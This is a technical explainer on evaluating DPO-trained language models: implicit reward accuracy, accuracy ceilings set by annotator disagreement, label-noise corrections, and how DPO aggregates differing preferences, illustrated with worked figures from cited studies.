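The difference between the two accuracies matters when developers report how much DPO improved a model. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance built to make video advertisements for TikTok. A language model selects a creative strategy and then writes a detailed draft, which other software turns into a video. For each product, the researchers showed users 12 videos and compared click-through rates. They used the output behind the video with the highest rate as the chosen response and the output behind the video with the lowest rate as the rejected response.

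They evaluated the model on 5,000 held-out pairs for each stage, before and after DPO:

| Model | Scoring method | Strategy selection | Draft writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Sequence likelihood | 49.72% | 50.64% | 50.18% |
| After DPO | Implicit reward | 56.48% | 58.34% | 57.41% |

The first row is a ranking accuracy and the second is an implicit reward accuracy, so the 7-point increase reflects both a change in the model and a change in the measure. Bu and colleagues explain the two scoring rules in an appendix. Using both is understandable, because the model before DPO is the reference model, and scoring it by implicit reward would make every pair a tie.

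The second row alone still shows that DPO shifted the model towards the kinds of output that had earned more clicks. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so 57.41% is far above the 50% that random changes in probability would give. But the figures don't show that the model now gives the more successful output the higher probability in 57% of pairs. If its starting deficits were typically tens of nats and DPO moved the log-ratios by only a few, its ranking accuracy could still be close to 50%. A like-for-like comparison would report sequence likelihood for both models.

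It would also help to know whether the chosen outputs became more probable. The DPO loss included an extra term that rewards a higher likelihood for the chosen output, mainly to keep the model's output in a valid format. This term should limit displacement, but we can't confirm that from an accuracy figure.

The term "implicit reward accuracy" can also refer to a different measure. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests how reward models handle altered inputs, includes DPO-trained models. When the reference model is unavailable, it sets the reference probability to 1 for every response. The implicit reward then reduces to $\beta$ times the policy's log-probability, and its accuracy is the same as ranking accuracy. For the pair in the first table, the rewards would be −12.2 for the chosen response and −11.6 for the rejected one, so the pair, which counted as correct with the reference model,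 would count as wrong.

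## How high can accuracy go when annotators disagree?

A perfectly trained DPO policy gives the higher implicit reward to whichever response most people prefer. It still wouldn't score 100% on a test set, because some of the labels come from people in the minority. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the test label comes from one annotator picked at random. Predicting A is then right 70% of the time, and no predictor that sees only the text can expect to do better on this pair.

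In general, if a share $p$ of annotators prefers one of the two responses, the best expected accuracy on the pair is $\max(p, 1-p)$. The accuracy ceiling of a dataset is the average of this quantity over its pairs:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big]$$

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so nobody knows $p$. Developers often have an agreement rate, measured on a smaller set of pairs that two or more people labeled. This rate limits where the accuracy ceiling can be, but it is not the ceiling itself. Many researchers treat it as the ceiling, and Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) list examples from research papers, university lectures and online discussions in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

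### From the agreement rate to the ceiling

Two annotators agree on a pair if both prefer the first response or both prefer the second. If they choose independently, this happens with probability

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With a 70% majority, a second annotator matches the first one's label 58% of the time ($a$ = 0.49 + 0.09), while a model that always picks the majority's favourite matches it 70% of the time. The model does better because the second annotator sometimes sides with the minority.

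The same is true of any pair. Let $m$ be the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Since $1-m \le m$, we have $(1-m)^2 \le m(1-m)$, so $a \le m^2 + m(1-m) = m$. Averaging over all pairs shows that the ceiling $C$ is at least the average agreement rate $A$.

For an upper limit, solve the agreement formula for $m$, which gives $m = (1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$. The square root is a concave function, so taking the root of an average gives at least as large a number as averaging the roots. Together, the two results are

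$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If annotators agree 73% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy is between 73% and 84%, depending on how their disagreement is spread across pairs. If they split 84 to 16 on every pair, they agree 73% of the time and the ceiling is 84%. If they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 54%, they also agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but the ceiling is 73%.

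These limits are a special case of a result by Cover and Hart about the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new example by copying the label of the most similar known one. With unlimited data, this amounts to predicting one annotator's label by copying another's. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) states the result as an inequality for any number of classes. With two classes, if copying is wrong 27% of the time, the lowest possible error is 16%, which gives the same 84% accuracy ceiling. In *On the Cover-Hart Inequality*, Gneiting (2012) explains that someone with unlimited data can at best have half the error of someone who has seen a single observation.

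Richie and colleagues confirmed by simulation that a model's accuracy can exceed the annotators' agreement rate. Two simulated annotators labeled examples at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number $x$. A logistic regression learned from 1,000 of their labels and then predicted their labels on 100 new examples. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while their kappa with each other was only 0.16. Because the two labels were equally common, these values correspond to a model accuracy of about 67% and an annotator agreement rate of about 58%. With that agreement rate, the ceiling on accuracy can be as high as 70%, so the model's 67% is possible.

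In further simulations, the model often beat the agreement rate even when the annotators had different thresholds. It did worse when the annotators relied heavily on information that the model lacked. An earlier review by Boguslav and Cohen found 20 real systems, in six papers, that also exceeded the agreement rate.

### What the limits assume

The formula for $a$ assumes the two labels on a pair are drawn independently from the same population of annotators. The test labels must come from that population too, so an agreement rate among a company's researchers doesn't limit accuracy on labels from crowdworkers.

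Asking the same person twice can underestimate how often two people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that two different annotators disagree at least as often as one annotator does with their own earlier answer, and that the gap measures how much of the disagreement is persistent. Suppose half of all annotators always prefer A and half always prefer B. Each person agrees with themselves 100% of the time, but two random people agree only 50% of the time. The accuracy ceiling for a predictor is also 50%, unless its input identifies the annotator whose label it has to match.

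The way developers collect labels can also make them dependent. If every annotator sees the same response first and chooses it out of habit, they agree 100% of the time, but a model that doesn't know the order can do no better than chance. Randomizing the order separately for each annotator removes this effect, as does keeping annotators from discussing their answers.

The limits also assume that annotators must choose one of the two responses and can't call a tie. The ceiling applies to any predictor, including ones that compare two responses directly. An implicit reward gives each response a single score, so it can't reproduce cyclic majority preferences, where most annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its ceiling may therefore be lower.

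### Majority labels

Developers can raise the ceiling by collecting several labels per pair and keeping the majority's choice. A majority of three independent annotators matches the preference of the whole population with probability $3m^2 - 2m^3$, and larger groups do better:

| Share of the population with the majority preference | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
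| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 84% | 84% | 93% | 97% |

Majority voting helps little on close pairs and not at all on evenly divided ones, so its effect on a whole dataset depends on how the disagreement is distributed. In the dataset with 73% agreement where every pair has an 84% majority, labels from five annotators raise the accuracy ceiling from 84% to 97%. In the other dataset with 73% agreement, where pairs are either unanimous or evenly divided, the ceiling stays at 73% however many people vote.

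The accuracy ceiling depends on whether each test label comes from one annotator or from a vote, even when the pairs and the annotators are the same. Anyone comparing an accuracy figure with a ceiling therefore needs to know how the test labels were produced.

### Correcting for wrong labels

So far the target has been the label itself. Developers may be more interested in how often the model is right about the underlying answer, if there is one. (Whether disagreement reflects mistakes or differences of opinion is a question for the next section.) Let $q$ be the share of labels that are right and $t$ the model's accuracy against the underlying answer. If the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

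$$M = tq + (1-t)(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{M+q-1}{2q-1}$$

If 84% of labels are right and the measured accuracy $M$ is 70%, then the true accuracy $t$ is 0.54/0.68, or about 79%. A perfect model would have a measured accuracy of 84%.

This correction fails when the model and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes. Both might find the same pairs difficult, or the model might have learned a habit from the annotators, such as favouring longer answers. With 84% of labels right and a measured accuracy of 70%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 54%, if the model agrees with every wrong label, to 86%, if it disagrees with every one. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes can fall below that bound, as in the 54% case.

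$q$ also has to describe the labels in the test set, not a single annotator's judgements. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a scoring formula for travel itineraries and tested it on the judgements of 203 travel experts. Three experts compared each of 1,468 pairs, and the majority's choice became the label. The formula, which uses 13 weights fitted to these judgements and isn't a trained reward model, matched 60.29% of the labels. From the agreement rate between experts, Qu and colleagues estimated that a single expert is right 83.9% of the time, and they corrected the formula's accuracy to 68.9%. But if each expert is right 84% of the time, the majority label is right about 93% of the time, and the corrected accuracy is only about 62%.

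They also checked their error model by using it to predict how often all three experts agree. The prediction was about 59%, which matches the data. We can learn almost nothing from this match about whether experts are equally reliable on every pair. With only two possible answers, three votes are either unanimous or split two to one, so the pairwise agreement rate determines the share of unanimous votes whatever the error model. A third answer was possible here, but the published rates imply that the experts gave three different answers on only about 3% of pairs.

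Wrong labels do less harm in training data than in test data. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained explicit reward models on four preference datasets after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of pairs. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. If 70% of labels favor one response, swapping 30% of them at random lowers that share to 58%, so the same response still has the majority. Swapping 30% of the test labels as well would have lowered a model's measured accuracy from 75% to 60%.

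### Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a measure of agreement for paired comparisons in 1940. Suppose $s$ annotators each compare every pair among $n$ items. For each pair of items, count how many pairs of annotators made the same choice, and let $\Sigma$ be the total. The coefficient, as *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) gives it, is

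$$u = \frac{2\Sigma}{\binom{s}{2}\binom{n}{2}} - 1$$

The denominator is the largest possible number of agreements, so $u$ is $2A-1$. It is 1 when all annotators agree on everything and averages 0 when they choose at random. The ceiling is between $(1+u)/2$ and $(1+\sqrt{u})/2$.

Suppose four annotators compare three responses to one prompt. They prefer A to B by 4 votes to 0, prefer B to C by 3 to 1, and split 2 to 2 on A and C. Of the six pairs of annotators, 6 agree on the first comparison, 3 on the second and 2 on the third. That is 11 agreements out of 18, so the agreement rate $A$ is 61% and $u$ is 0.22. The ceiling would then be between 61% and 74%.

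When more than two annotators choose between two options, at least two must agree, so total disagreement is impossible. According to R Documentation's *Kendall's Coefficient of Agreement*, the coefficient's minimum is $-1/(s-1)$ when the number of annotators, $s$, is even and $-1/s$ when it is odd. With four annotators, the minimum is $-1/3$, which occurs when every vote is split 2 to 2.

Kendall and Babington Smith's test of whether $u$ differs from zero shows only whether agreement exceeds chance. In an example from Real Statistics' *Kendall's coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons*, eight food critics compare five factors in choosing a restaurant. Their $u$ is 0.24 and the p-value is 0.003, so they clearly share some preferences. Yet two critics agree on only 62% of comparisons on average, and the ceiling on accuracy could be as low as 62%.

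### Agreement rates in published datasets

For years researchers quoted two annotator agreement rates from early work on RLHF, which Shen and colleagues give as 76% for a summarization dataset and 73% for general instructions. When annotators choose between two responses, these rates would imply accuracy ceilings of 76% to 86% and 73% to 84%, respectively. Both rates predate current models, whose responses are often much closer in quality.

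Agreement rates vary across newer datasets. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students compared Chinese responses to 300 prompts, with ties allowed, and their agreement rates ranged from 77% to 80%. Qu and colleagues' travel experts agreed 72% of the time, but they compared only itineraries that had passed automatic checks for format and common sense, which removed the obvious failures.

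*SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, had three annotators choose among four labels for each sample. All three agreed on 39% of samples, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. These figures imply that two annotators agree about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they guess. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs. The published vote counts imply an agreement rate of 58%, compared with 50% by chance.

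| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Options | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, people | 3 students | A, B, tie | 77–80% |
| Jin and colleagues, AI | 6 language models | Scores for A and B | 90–96% |
| Qu and colleagues | 3 travel experts | A, B, neither | 72% |
| *SocialArena* | 3 people | Four labels | 57% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5 designers | A, B | 58% |

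Ranking the annotators by these rates would be wrong, because the rates also depend on the number of options and the choice of pairs. A third or fourth option gives people another way to disagree, and the formulas for two options no longer apply exactly. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed less when they compared six systems, several of them similar in quality, than when they compared three systems of clearly different quality. A ceiling therefore applies to a particular set of pairs, and developers can't use an agreement rate from one dataset to set the ceiling for another.

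### Why AI labels raise the ceiling

Jin and colleagues' six AI annotators agreed with each other on 90% to 96% of pairs. If we can fairly approximate each label as a choice between two options, even the lowest of these rates implies a ceiling of at least 90%. The ceiling is 100% when all labels come from one model that always gives the same answer to the same pair, or from a fixed rule, such as preferring the larger model's response as in the Olmo 3 data.

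Labels can become more predictable, which raises the ceiling on accuracy, without getting closer to human judgement. Jin and colleagues built their final dataset from GPT-4's labels alone, and GPT-4 agreed with the three students on 79%, 89% and 84% of pairs. A policy that reproduced GPT-4's labels perfectly would have an implicit reward accuracy of 100% but would still disagree with the first student on about one pair in five.

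The second student agreed more often with every AI annotator (83% to 90%) than with either of the other students (79% and 80%). If we looked only at this student, the AI labels would seem better than human ones. The first student agreed with the AI annotators 74% to 80% of the time, about as often as with the other two students. With three people and 300 pairs, we can't tell which of these two students is more typical. The high agreement among the models could come from recognizing the better answer or from sharing the same biases, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

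AI annotators don't always agree either. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models to compare responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Agreement between models was low. Even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two responses were shown in the opposite order.

Ai and colleagues report a human reliability of 0.97 to 0.98 for the same benchmark, but warn that this doesn't define a limit on human performance. They obtained it by splitting the data in half and comparing the average popularity of each advertisement position in the two halves. If 55% of people prefer one position to another in every conversation, a large enough sample will consistently give that result, but no model can predict individual choices with more than 55% accuracy.

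### The two ceilings in TASTE

Zhu and colleagues publish accuracy ceilings alongside their models' accuracy, which is unusual. Their TASTE dataset covers nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. For each criterion, five designers compared the outputs of four image generators on 80 prompts, with six pairs per prompt. Overall, the vote was 5 to 0 on 17.3% of comparisons, 4 to 1 on 36.1% and 3 to 2 on 46.6%. Zhu and colleagues trained explicit preference models, but a ceiling depends only on the labels, so the same reasoning applies to implicit rewards.

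The first ceiling is the average share of votes on the winning side, which is 0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6, or 0.741. The second assumes that an ideal model is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 votes and guesses on 3–2 votes. This gives 0.173 + 0.361 + 0.233, or 0.767.

Both calculations overstate how predictable the designers are, because a small panel produces majorities even by chance. Suppose five people toss coins instead of looking at the designs. They will vote 5 to 0 in 2 cases out of 32, 4 to 1 in 10 cases, and 3 to 2 in 20. The average winning share is then (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6)/32, or 0.6875. The second formula gives the same figure, but the true ceiling for coin tosses is 0.5.

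The paper's table of reference statistics has a related error. It lists the average winning share for random raters as 0.625, which is actually the proportion of 3–2 votes (20/32). The distribution in the paper's appendix gives an average of 0.6875, so the designers' 0.741 is about 5 points above chance, not 12. The finding that designers agree more often than chance still holds, because the statistical tests compare whole distributions with the correct probabilities.

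The agreement rate doesn't have this bias, because it never compares a vote with itself. At 57.6%, it limits the ceiling for a single designer's label to 69.5%, well below 74.1%. The vote counts narrow the range further. These two populations of designers would produce the published proportions of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes, and they have the lowest and highest ceilings of all populations that would:

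| Population | Ceiling for one designer's label | Ceiling for the majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided on 53% of pairs, 79% majority on 47% | 63% | 70% |
| 67% majority on 96% of pairs, unanimous on 4% | 69% | 81% |

Zhu and colleagues measure their models against the majority of five, so the last column applies. Their accuracies of 0.741 and 0.767 both lie within its range, but we can't conclude from the data that either is the limit. They warn that any accuracy above 0.78 is suspect, but if the second population is the right one, a model could legitimately score slightly higher than that.

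Zhu and colleagues describe 0.741 as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, but their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. In a 3–2 vote, each of the three designers on the winning side should be compared with a 2–2 tie among the others, which scores half a point, and each of the two on the losing side with a 3–1 majority against them, which scores zero. The average is 0.3, not the 0.6 that the formula gives. Excluding each designer's own vote lowers the overall accuracy to 60%, and five people choosing at random then score 50%, as they should.

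By the corrected figure, Zhu and colleagues' best model, at 61.1% accuracy, is about level with a single designer, rather than 13 points below as they describe it. It could still improve a lot. On pairs where all five designers agreed, the model was right only 65% of the time, while an ideal predictor would be right on at least 90% of such pairs in either of the two populations.

The ceiling is more uncertain when there are fewer annotators. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studied a dataset of texts with emotion labels from about 3.4 annotators each. For a seven-category version of the task, treating vote shares as the true label probabilities gave a minimum error rate of 25.8%. Correcting for the small number of annotators raised it to 39.1%. The classifier tested had an error rate of 38.8%, so it was 13 points short of the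 ceiling by the first estimate and already at it by the second.

### Sampling error and accuracy above the ceiling

Measured accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test set. For $N$ independent pairs and an accuracy of $a$, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/N}$. At 70% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, it is about 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 67% to 73%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many pairs.

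Pairs that share a prompt or a response aren't fully independent, so the real error is often larger. TASTE has 480 pairs per criterion but only 80 prompts. In one validation test, the scoring formula of Qu and colleagues agreed with the experts 60.29% of the time, with a 95% interval of 53% to 67%. The best language model judge scored 0.2 points lower, a difference far too small to be meaningful at this sample size.

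When two models are tested on the same 1,000 pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree affect the comparison. If one model scores 72% and the other 70%, and they disagree on 100 pairs, the better model got 60 of those right and the other got 40. The standard error of the difference is then about 1 point. If they disagree on 300 pairs, it is about 1.7 points, and a 2-point lead could easily be chance.

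The ceiling also has sampling error. An agreement rate of 78% measured on 300 pairs has a standard error of 2.4 points, so both limits calculated from it are uncertain too.

Expected accuracy cannot exceed the true ceiling, so a measured accuracy above the estimated ceiling needs an explanation, which may be chance. If the ceiling is 84%, a score of 88% is only slightly more than one standard error too high on 100 pairs, but about four standard errors too high on 1,000. The correction for wrong labels converts that 88% to a true accuracy of 106%, so at least one of the correction's assumptions must be false.

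Inoshita treats such results as a warning sign with three possible causes: the estimated ceiling is too low, test labels have leaked into the training data, or the ceiling and the score are based on different kinds of labels. The third occurs, for example, when developers compare accuracy on majority labels with a ceiling for single labels. Leakage is a particular risk with preference data because the same prompts and responses often appear in several datasets.

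Shared bias can have the same effect. If a small group of annotators labeled both the training and the test pairs, a model can learn that group's habits and predict its labels better than an agreement rate from a wider population would allow. The accuracy is real, but it measures how well the model has learned that group's preferences. Developers can test for this by having new annotators label the same test pairs.

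## Is annotator disagreement error or difference of opinion?

Suppose 60% of annotators' choices favour response A over response B. Every annotator may have been unsure, with a 60% chance of choosing A, or 60% of them may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. The labels look the same in both cases, and a model that doesn't know who is choosing can be at most 60% accurate.

The policy should behave differently in the two cases. If everyone is unsure, a policy that always writes A loses very little, but if there are two firm groups, it always gives 40% of users the response they like less. A model given each annotator's identity could reach 100% accuracy on the firm groups but only 60% on the unsure annotators.

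A third possibility is that 20% of annotators prefer A and the other 80% see no difference and choose at random, which again gives A 60% of the choices. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that developers can't tell such cases apart from anonymous choices, however many they collect. Any test for distinguishing two of these populations will be wrong at least half the time on one of them. The labels therefore can't show developers whether to average the disagreement away, personalize the responses or ask annotators for more information.

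### Asking the same person twice

Test–retest reliability is the extent to which people give the same answer when they face the same question again. For preference pairs, we can measure it as the share of repeated pairs on which a person chooses the same response both times. In each row below, the gap between the two percentages is the persistent part of the disagreement:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person contradicts their earlier answer |
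|---|---|---|
| Everyone unsure, 60% chance of A | 48% | 48% |
| 60% firmly for A, 40% firmly for B | 48% | 0% |
| 20% firmly for A, 80% with no preference | 48% | 40% |

The comparison assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement. People who remember their first answer may repeat it and seem more consistent than they are, so researchers usually wait before asking again. But if they wait too long, some people will have changed their minds for good reasons.

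*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small direct test. Participants compared two responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first rated a response much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better, but these groups had only 46 and 29 pairs, so the difference could be chance. Answering "about the same" the second time seems to have counted as a change, so participants may have reversed their preference in fewer than 32% of cases.

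If we treat these answers as choices between two options, the limits from the previous section apply to them too. With a self-agreement rate of 68%, the highest possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%, even for a model with perfect information about each participant. We can't tell from the study how much of the disagreement between people is persistent, because no two participants judged the same pairs.

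*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured both kinds of agreement, but for labels of social-influence techniques, not preferences. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was about 0.32 between annotators and 0.44 between one annotator's first and second rounds. Annotators therefore disagreed with their own earlier labels about four fifths as much as they disagreed with each other. Some of the disagreement with their own labels may have come from learning, since they gained experience between the rounds.

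### What do annotators disagree about?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets with several human judgements per pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging.

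The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
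| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or faulty output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes, not annotator error. The table makes this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with one another about those causes (kappa was just under 0.6). A difference in length may explain why two people chose differently, but it doesn't show that either would make the same choice again.

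Disagreement is better evidence of firm views when annotators have strong preferences in opposite directions, because people who barely see a difference should seldom report a strong preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. But participants in the memory study failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" judgements, so some of these strong preferences are probably unstable too.

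Next, Zhang and colleagues tested whether explicit reward models could distinguish pairs that split annotators from pairs they agreed on. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scores, separated the two responses nearly as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The average gap between its rewards for the two responses was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on pairs with strong preferences in both directions.

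They also used the size of the gap to predict which pairs strongly divided annotators. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry reward models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every annotator's label instead gave 0.44 and 0.49.

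A model that predicted both an average reward and a spread did better, with 0.62 and 0.58. Comparing accuracy would have missed this difference, because the model scored almost the same as the majority-label Bradley–Terry model, 66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref and 68.4% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues did not test implicit rewards, but DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry loss and also gives each response a single number.

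### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some annotations don't express a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four types:

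- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one.
- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording may produce a different answer.
- A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, for example when an annotator misreads the instructions.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may still be unsettled.

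Repeating questions can expose the first three problems but not differences in interpretation. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently and still disagree about what the question means rather than about the responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

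Most of the pairs are not exact repeats, so these are not test–retest rates. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the rest, the annotator had scored two different responses. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs, one prompt really was more harmful than the other. When they allowed for this and counted only large discrepancies, the share fell to 11.6%.

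For the three prompt pairs considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But annotators as a group also found the first wording more dangerous, rating it 80 on average against 65 for the second. This shared reaction to wording is not random error, and it may mean that the prompts weren't quite equivalent.

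PRISM contains 44 cases in which someone gave inconsistent scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. In one case, a person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but this follows largely from their method, since they used that label when they couldn't imagine a stable preference about the content. Some of the repeats may also not have been separate occasions, because after the first turn of a conversation PRISM shows participants two responses from the same model together, and these can be identical.

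In a separate analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each PluriHarms annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. They treated a high ratio of the first to the second as inconsistency. The more consistent half of annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix describes a simulation with five annotators per prompt in which 17 verdicts changed. If the 18.6% comes from this simulation, it is based on only about 91 prompts.

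This result shows that the choice of annotators matters, but it doesn't show that the removed ratings were mistakes. A theme contains both mild and serious prompts. Someone who weighs the details of each prompt will give more varied ratings than someone who considers everything on the topic harmful, so the filter may have removed ratings from careful but more permissive annotators.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge many of their study's limits. Their classifications are interpretations, and one researcher decided which PluriHarms prompts should count as more harmful. They examined only inconsistent cases in PRISM, so they can't say how common non-attitudes are overall. They leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. They also accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

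Both datasets contain scores, and a person's scores can change without changing which response they prefer. Someone who gives two responses 70 and 50 one day and 90 and 70 the next still prefers the first one. We therefore can't infer from the 20% and 36% figures how many labels in a preference dataset would flip.

### What DPO fits when annotators differ

No matter why annotators disagree, training has to combine their choices into one reward per response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, after the voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to DPO.

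Let $D$ be the distribution from which developers draw the responses to a prompt when they build the dataset. The normalized Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning against a response from $D$, when a random annotator chooses:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big]$$

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards satisfy

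$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))\big] = B(y)$$

for every response. The left side increases with $\hat r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward.

If all annotators share the same Bradley–Terry reward, the Borda order is the same as the reward order, whatever $D$ is. If they differ, the order can depend on which other responses are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size:

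| Response | Reward, group 1 | Reward, group 2 | Average reward | Borda count without C | Borda count with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.499 | 0.62 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.501 | 0.55 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 0.34 |

Adding C reverses the order of A and B, even though C is nobody's favourite. Group 2 likes A less than B but still usually chooses A over C, while group 1 usually chooses C over B. More data would not fix this, because the reversal comes from the set of responses and not from sampling error. Accuracy on the pair A and B would hardly change, since annotators are almost evenly divided and either order is right about half the time.

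Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to see how often this could happen with real opinions. They estimated rewards for groups with different political leanings and varied how often each answer option appeared in comparisons. Varying these frequencies could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136.

### When the majority's favourite is worse on average

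Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. For the low-income users, the same information could decide whether they can afford college. Here is a version with invented utilities:

| Response | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average utility |
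|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Explains the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

If users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of high-income users and almost no low-income users prefer the response without the grant. That response gets 58% of the choices overall, even though the response with the grant has the higher average utility.

A policy whose implicit reward favours leaving out the grant therefore has an expected accuracy of 58% on this pair, compared with 42% for a policy that favours explaining it. If the test label is the majority vote of a large panel, the figures are close to 100% and 0%. The 58% is an average of 73% for high-income users and nearly 0% for low-income users. A developer who knew which group each label came from could report accuracy separately for each group.

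Ideal DPO training on these choices gives a margin of 0.34 in favour of leaving out the grant. With $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the reference model's probability ratio of omission to explanation by about 31. Maximizing average utility with the same penalty would instead shift the log of that ratio by 12 nats towards the explanation.

Collecting more anonymous labels wouldn't correct this. If every user preferred the shorter response by 0.34, the pooled choices would be the same, but leaving out the grant would be the right policy. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that no method can reliably learn the order of average rewards from anonymous choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such failures by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. In this example, a policy that never explains the grant has a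 distortion of 2.0/0.8, or 2.5.

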